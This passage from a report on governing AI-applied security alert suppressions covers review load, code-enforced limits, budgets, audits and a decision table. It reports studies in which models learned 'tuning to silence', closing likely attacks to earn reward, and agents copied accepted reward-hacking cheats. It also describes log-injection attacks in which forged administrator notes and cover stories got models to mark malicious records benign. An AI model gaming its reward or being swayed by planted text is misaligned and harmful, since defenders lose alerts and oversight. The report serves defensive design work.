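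Approvers such as Costa become responsible for the changes they approve, which gives them a reason to read each one properly. Reviewers of AI-written code seem to want clear responsibility. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3 per cent named unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6 per cent for human-written changes.

Reviewers also catch gross errors, even when they spend only two minutes on a decision. They don't need the job log to see that an exclusion has no machine name or covers a whole directory tree. Software can catch many of these errors too, but a person may notice things nobody wrote a test for, such as the missing access policy in the Zoom instruction.

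But it is only fair to hold reviewers responsible if they had time to do the work. If Costa makes 1,200 decisions in a month, Costa's name on an entry doesn't show that anyone examined the evidence.

### Making review easier, and testing it

Grouping similar proposals saves the most review time. If the agent drafts the backup exclusion separately for 40 servers, a reviewer can check the shared evidence once. Suppose the 400 proposals fall into 60 groups, each group comes up for renewal as a unit, and each decision on a group takes 15 minutes. The long-run load is 180 decisions a month, or 45 hours instead of 200.

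When reviewers approve proposals in batches, one bad proposal can get through with 39 good ones. Software should group proposals only if they concern the same rule and program, and should point out any that differ, such as one for a server where somebody started `agent.exe` by hand. The exclusions should stay separate after approval, because merging their conditions would cover combinations that nobody checked. An intruder might also try to exploit tired reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

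Reviewers also need to see what each exclusion would remove. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, including a few of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking. An exclusion's condition doesn't show what it would remove either, so the request should also include the backtest, the results of replaying recorded attacks and the overlapping rules.

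A link to the matching lines of the backup job log makes a proposed exclusion easier to check than a longer explanation from the model does. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, although they help when they make the answer easy to check. The same research found that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer could therefore judge whether several alerts are harmless before seeing the proposed exclusion. This takes longer, so a team might reserve it for broad exclusions.

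A second AI's review of the proposal may not save time either. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted defects. Those given an AI-generated review concentrated on the places it mentioned and found no more of the serious defects than those who worked alone. The reviews came from GPT-4, which is now old, but even developers given a review that named every planted defect still had to check each comment and didn't finish any faster.

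Planting bad proposals in the queue would test whether reviewers are paying attention. Each month, a colleague could take 20 sound proposals and spoil them, for example by widening a path or attaching a job log from the wrong server. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours. Software must prevent a planted proposal from ever taking effect, even if someone approves it, and the audit trail should mark it as a test. Reviewers should know that tests occur but not which proposals they are.

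Twenty tests give only a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 15, their true rate could be between about 53 and 89 per cent. If they keep catching the same share for three months, the range narrows to about 63 to 84 per cent. Bono's planted verdicts show that the method can measure reviewers' mistakes, but no study here shows that planting verdicts reduces them. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the tests, so the colleague should base new ones on real mistakes.

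Planted proposals would also help interpret a rising approval rate, which Yu and colleagues could not do with confidence. The agent has probably improved if reviewers refuse fewer proposals but still catch the planted ones, whereas if they catch fewer of those too, they have probably stopped reading closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how often people disagree with an agent over time, rotating them between tasks and dropping targets that reward volume. Rotation seems worth trying because it takes little effort, though a reviewer new to the queue may not know the backup system well enough to question the evidence.

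The simplest remedy is to limit how many proposals the agent may submit. Forty hours of review a month allows 240 ten-minute decisions, enough for 80 new proposals and the 160 expiry decisions they lead to. The agent would rank its drafts by how much noise they remove and how little detection they give up, then submit the best 80. The rest of the noise would stay in the queue, unless the team lets software apply some of the narrowest suppressions within limits that code enforces.

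## Which suppressions could a model apply without a person approving each one?

A model could reasonably apply a suppression without a person's approval if the suppression is narrow, expires within days and affects a rule with a tested backup, and if the system records every match the suppression hides. The model could remove or narrow suppressions more freely than it adds them, because a mistaken removal or narrowing brings alerts back where people notice them. The evidence comes mostly from simulations and neighbouring fields such as code review, so a team should start by letting the model handle a small share of its suppressions.

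### Limits that ordinary code enforces

The team can replace individual approval with a program, containing no AI, that sits between the model and the monitoring system. The model submits each exclusion to the program, which applies it only if it meets fixed conditions, regardless of how the model justifies it. The program might refuse any exclusion that contains a wildcard, names no machine, or narrows a rule that is on a protected list or is the only one covering a particular activity.

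An instruction to the model is a much weaker limit. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that either fixes or silences warnings in Java code. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to prefer a comment that silences one line over an annotation that can silence a whole class, because the annotation may hide warnings about code written later. The model could still choose the annotation. The short list of tools is a firmer limit, since at this step the model can only read lines, write a change and declare the job finished.

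A "no wildcards" rule is hard to enforce because a partial path match works like a wildcard. For example, a Sigma exclusion for any path that *ends with* `\Windows\System32\csrss.exe` covers more than the protected system file. Dhananjeyan and U point out that an intruder can create folders with those names inside a user's own directory without special rights. The program should therefore require complete paths, check every value inside a list, and refuse exclusions that depend only on the command line, which an intruder also controls.

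None of these checks can establish that the excluded activity is harmless. They also rely on coverage labels that are often wrong.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured how much a fixed policy protects a security team from a model's mistakes. The tests ran on a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 26 types of attack. When Gemini models were allowed to close any alert they confidently judged harmless, they removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms but left analysts with no alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected.

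In a later design with better detection, severe signals and high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close only the rest. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, although it lost four attacks in three further simulations. Among the original 127 attacks, it closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that reached analysts. This is a good argument against letting a model suppress a rule without approval when no other rule covers the same attack.

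The policy also required the model to state a confidence of at least 0.9 before closing an alert. Small models that Canale had trained stated 0.9 every time, so this requirement never stopped them from closing an alert. The program should use only properties it can measure itself.

### Limiting the damage from a bad suppression

A short expiry limits how long a bad exclusion lasts if it passes the checks. A person's exclusion might run for 90 days and a model's for seven. But the model can draft the same exclusion again on day eight, and repeating this every week would make the exclusion effectively permanent. The program should therefore treat a near-identical exclusion as a renewal and send the second renewal to a person. If the noise lasts that long, the reviewer will have two weeks of hidden matches to use in judging the exclusion.

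The team can also test each exclusion in a trial that only records what it would hide. In a seven-day trial of the backup exclusion, about 93 alerts would still reach analysts, while software noted which ones the exclusion would have removed. If an analyst escalated one of those, the program would reject the exclusion. Analysts shouldn't see the notes, because Bono's experiment suggests that a "harmless" label would sway them. A trial can reveal that an exclusion covers more than its description, but attacks are so rare that most trials will contain none, and analysts still receive the noise during the trial.

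A daily cap on suppressions applied without approval limits how many mistakes build up before somebody notices. With a cap of ten a day, a fault that takes three days to discover affects at most 30 suppressions. However, an exclusion covering ten servers counts the same toward the cap as an exclusion covering one, and the cap still allows up to 3,650 suppressions a year.

Automatic rollback removes a suppression when something goes wrong. The suppressed activity won't raise an alert, so the trigger has to be something else. It could be an unfamiliar program starting `agent.exe` in the record of hidden matches, or a nightly replay of recorded attacks that no longer raises the expected alert. Removing the suppression brings back only future alerts, so the rollback program should also rerun the rule over the time the suppression was in force and queue any matches, though the intruder may have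 finished by then.

These controls fail if the model can change them. The agent's account should be able to submit proposals but not approve them, and it should have no access to the protected list, the coverage labels, the cap or the recorded attacks. This protection depends on whoever can approve proposals, which in a busy team may be another model.

### A budget for each rule

A limit on each exclusion does not limit their total. Suppose the program accepts any exclusion that removes no more than 2 per cent of a rule's original matches, meaning everything the rule would match with no exclusions. Forty such exclusions remove 40 × 2 = 80 per cent if they don't overlap. If each one removes a random 2 per cent, some overlap, and the total is

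$$1-(1-0.02)^{40}\approx 0.55$$

Adding up percentages therefore doesn't give the total. The program has to run the rule without its exclusions over stored logs and count the matches that at least one exclusion hides:

$$\text{budget used}=\frac{\text{matches that at least one exclusion hides}}{\text{matches with no exclusions}}$$

The program must measure each new exclusion against all of the rule's matches, including those already suppressed. If it used only the alerts that the rule still raises, the baseline would shrink with every exclusion and the overall decline in alerts would be hard to see.

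Each rule could have a budget of, say, 10 per cent for suppressions that no person has approved. Once these suppressions have used up the budget, a person has to approve any more. When one of them expires, its share becomes available again. The 10 per cent figure is a guess, and a team would have to adjust it.

Under this budget, a person reviews the backup exclusion because it hides 400 of the shadow-copy rule's 500 monthly alerts. The exclusion is narrow and probably right, but the review is worth ten minutes because few others would remove as much noise in that time.

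Volume is an imperfect measure of lost detection, though. Forty exclusions that each hide one alert a month, from forty different programs, hide only 8 per cent of that rule's matches but leave forty programs unwatched. A second limit should cap the number of distinct combinations of program, machine and account that a rule ignores. The ban on wildcards is still necessary, because an exclusion for a directory that produced no matches last month would count toward neither limit.

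Separate budgets can also miss a gap across several rules. Ayenson's *Agentic Frameworks*, a paper from Elastic, suggests that an agent could look for trends among exclusions and recommend similar ones for other rules. If five rules detect the deletion of shadow copies and each makes a small exception for the same program, none of them will detect that program deleting shadow copies. Before applying an exclusion, the software that applies exclusions should check whether the other rules for that technique already have the same one.

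### What a random audit can establish

The team can also audit a random sample of the changes that took effect without approval. Suppose a model makes 5,000 changes in a year. Auditors examine 300 of them, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each, and find none that are harmful. The true rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate the chance of a clean sample is

$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.05$$

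A limit of one per cent means that up to 50 of the 5,000 suppressions could be harmful. To lower that limit to five with the same confidence, auditors would have to examine about 2,250 of the suppressions and find none harmful, which would take 375 hours.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise harm when they see it. If they catch only 54 per cent of it, like the analysts shown wrong verdicts in Bono's experiment, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a true rate of about 1.8 per cent, or 92 harmful suppressions.

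Auditors will also be unable to judge some changes from their text. At the rate in Dhananjeyan's hand check, they would leave about 68 of the 300 undecided. Those changes should stay in the audit, because the hardest cases may well include the harmful ones. Auditors should judge changes using the hidden matches and independent records such as job logs, without seeing the model's verdict, and count any change that nobody can explain as a failure.

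An audit is better at measuring ordinary mistakes than at catching an attacker, because an intruder may need only one exclusion, and a sample of 300 from 5,000 has a 6 per cent chance of including it. The result applies only to the model and instructions that produced the sample, so a new version needs a new audit.

A bad result should suspend the model's permission to apply suppressions. *Evaluation & QA*, a page in infosecb's Detection Engineering AI Maturity model, warns that tests which don't block bad output only display failures. It makes reliable tests the condition for giving an agent more freedom.

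### Tuning to silence

A model rewarded for reducing alerts may silence a rule instead of improving it. *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, from the same maturity model, calls this "tuning to silence", where the false-positive rate falls because the rule hardly ever fires.

People under pressure to clear a queue do this too, but training can build the tendency into a model. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a score for each answer and learns to score higher. Leaving out the points for citing evidence, the scores were:

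| | The alert is false | The alert shows an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model closes it | +1 | −1 |
| Model sends it for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is $p$, closing the alert earns $(1-p)-p=1-2p$ on average, while sending it for review earns $0.5p$. Closing therefore pays better whenever

$$1-2p>0.5p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<0.4$$

Under these scores, the model does best by closing an alert that has a 39 per cent chance of being an attack, which few security teams would accept.

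Before the reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts from types of attack it had not seen in training. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent across six runs. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five should have lowered the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.15, but the two runs with the higher penalty wrongly closed 43 and 70 per cent, compared with 57 and 68 per cent without it. Canale suspects that the model learned the incentive but could not test this directly. The test set was also small, at 83 alerts. The problem is avoidable, because further training on correct examples, without a reward, reduced wrongful closures to 13 per cent.

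A team that buys its model can create a similar pressure by telling the model to halve the number of alerts. The target should also include the share of recorded attacks that the detection rule still catches.

### Log text that an intruder wrote

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how often text planted in a log misleads a model. They put the text in fields that an intruder controls, such as web addresses and the usernames in failed logins, and asked GPT-4o mini to classify the malicious records. Commands to ignore previous instructions never worked. Forged notes from a security administrator, marking the entry as approved, made the model classify 68 per cent of the records as benign. Defences such as labelling the fields as untrusted cut this to 15 to 33 per cent.

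That model is old and small, but newer ones have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Canale let a simulated attacker rewrite the text after each failure, using only fields that a real attacker could control. Excluding attacks that each model had already closed without help, the attacker got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close 56 per cent within eight attempts and Gemini 4 to close 17 per cent, all at the first of four attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a note that an engineering team had authorised a debugger for an urgent fix, so a filter that looks for instructions would not catch them.

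The safest approach is not to count such text as evidence. If a log record mentions an authorised fix, the program should look for the authorisation in the company's change calendar, which the intruder would need separate access to alter. The team can also have one model read the raw records and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as path and account. Ordinary code then builds the exclusion from the form, so the free text never reaches the software that writes rules.

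Limiting an exclusion to one program on one server protects better against accidents than against intruders. A mistaken exclusion that narrow probably hides nothing important, but it may be enough for an intruder who planned it. The program that applies exclusions should therefore reject them for software that arrived recently or is missing from the company's inventory.

### Is a second model an independent check?

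A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it is a less independent check than a second person with separate evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models may therefore accept the same cover story, and their agreement would then be no evidence that the suppression is safe.

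It helps more to give the second model different evidence. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested gates that let an agent's action go ahead only if two model calls both approved it:

| What the second call used | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

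For the backup exclusion, a second model that reads the first one's summary of the job log adds little. A model that queries the backup system directly might find that no backup ran that night. But the independent source has to be reliable, because when the test degraded every source, the best combination still approved 41.4 per cent of unsafe proposals.

A different model seems to notice some errors that the original model misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. One review by the model that wrote the pieces and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by the original model. The two models together still missed more than four errors in ten, and the gain may have come from the second model being a stronger reviewer.

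Agents can also pick up bad practice from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to cheat. Each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' submissions. Only 4 per cent of agents cheated when the record held only honest work, but 94 per cent did when it included a cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

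In one of Vaid's experiments, a model reviewed the submissions before other agents saw them. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model that the workers used. This did not stop the cheat from spreading, as 59 of the 172 workers cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labeled "rejected".

An agent that drafts exclusions and consults earlier ones could copy a bad exclusion in the same way, including one that a reviewer had refused. The team could keep refused drafts in the audit trail but block agents from reading them, though Vaid did not test that remedy. Starting a fresh session for each rule may also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents that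 had never seen an accepted cheat.

These results may not carry over to suppressions. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A reviewer can also spot a broken rule more easily than an honest misjudgement about whether a backup is genuine.

A reviewing model is more useful if it has to produce something that code can check. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch demonstrated the fault, for example with an input and the wrong output it produced. To review an exclusion, the model could write an example log record that the exclusion would hide but the justification doesn't cover. Code can then test whether the exclusion hides that record.

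### Removing suppressions more freely than adding them

It makes sense to let a model delete or narrow exclusions under looser limits than for adding them, because people notice a wrongly removed exclusion sooner than a wrongly added one. This would also clear out old exclusions.

The program first has to establish that an edit narrows the exclusion. Deleting the machine name from the backup exclusion shortens the text but extends the exclusion to every machine. In one SigmaHQ revision, a maintainer removed an exclusion for one program and added one for another, so the number of exclusions stayed the same. The program should treat an edit as a removal only if the old version already hid every event that the new version would hide. That is certain when the model deletes a whole exclusion, takes a value out of a list or adds a condition with AND. The program should apply the limits for additions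 to any other edit.

Removing many exclusions at once could flood the alert queue. If a model deletes 50 old exclusions on a Friday evening, and each has been hiding 13 alerts a night, as the backup exclusion does, there will be 1,950 extra alerts by Monday morning. Analysts might disable the rules to cope, and they could easily miss a real attack in the meantime. An intruder could also plant text that prompts the model to remove exclusions, so that the extra alerts hide an attack.

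The record of hidden matches lets the program estimate how many alerts each removal will bring back. The program could limit the model to removals that together bring back no more than 20 alerts a day until an analyst has dealt with those alerts. The model could then remove exclusions like the backup one only one at a time, but it could remove any number that have hidden nothing for a year. If the system keeps no record of hidden matches, the program needs an estimate from stored logs before it allows a removal.

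### The case for more autonomy, and the case against

The main argument for letting a model apply suppressions on its own is that people can't keep up with the noise. Noise that nobody has time to deal with stays in the queue or leads someone to switch off a whole rule. Godgart (2026), in *New Ruxie power-up*, reports that Expel's weekly review of new alert types focused on those that became full incidents, because there were too many others, including noisy ones that needed tuning. Expel now has an agent that drafts rules and tuning recommendations, although a person still reviews every rule it writes.

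Canale's simulation gives some idea of the benefits and risks of automatic suppression. During a 12-hour warm-up, software with no language model learned which rules fired on harmless activity by which machines and accounts, then suppressed those combinations. False positives fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, but the share of attacks that the rules found also fell from 69 to 60 per cent, which means they missed about one in eight of the attacks they had been finding. A real company also can't be sure which activity in its warm-up period is harmless.

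People reject many of the changes that models propose. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used language models to refine alert rules for cloud services at a large internet company. Engineers accepted 375 of the 1,174 refined rules, or 32 per cent. Automatic deployment would have put the other 799 into effect too. Some of those may have been harmless but unnecessary, and the system's rules detect faults, not attacks.

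Letting a model suppress alerts without approval helps most when the false positives come from many sources. If hundreds of programs cause a few alerts each, people will never get through them all, and a model with a budget could reduce the noise substantially. But if one program causes 400 of a rule's 500 alerts, a person can remove most of the noise with one decision, and letting a model handle the rest adds risk for little benefit. A team can tell which case it faces by counting how many sources account for 80 per cent of its false positives.

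### A decision table

The table below is a synthesis, and no study has tested it as a whole. Where two rows apply, the stricter one decides.

| Change | Breadth | Anchor | Coverage | Reversibility | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or narrow a suppression | Shrinks | Any | Any | The team can restore it in minutes | The model, within the allowance for returning alerts |
| Throttle repeats for up to an hour | One program on named machines | Any | Any | The first alert still appears | The model, within the daily cap |
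| Add an exclusion | One full path, with named machines and account | Administrator rights or control of a service account | Another rule catches a replayed attack in the excluded activity | It ends in seven days, and the system keeps hidden matches | The model, after a trial run and within the rule's budget |
| Add an exclusion | One specific file | No special rights | Any | Any | A person |
| Add an exclusion | Any | Any | Sole coverage, or a protected rule | Any | A person |
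| Add an exclusion | Any | Any | Any | The system discards hidden matches | A person |
| Add an exclusion | Directory tree, wildcard or shared list | Any | Any | Any | Two people, one of them senior |
| Disable a rule or change the limits | Whole rule or more | Any | Any | Any | Two people, one of them senior; the model has no permission |

The backup exclusion meets every condition in the third row except the budget, so a person decides whether to apply it. Suppose a nightly indexing job on a third server causes 30 of the rule's remaining 100 alerts. An exclusion for that job would suppress 6 per cent of the rule's original matches, which is within the budget, so the model could apply it after a week's trial. If the job were still causing alerts when the second renewal was due, a person would decide whether to renew the exclusion.
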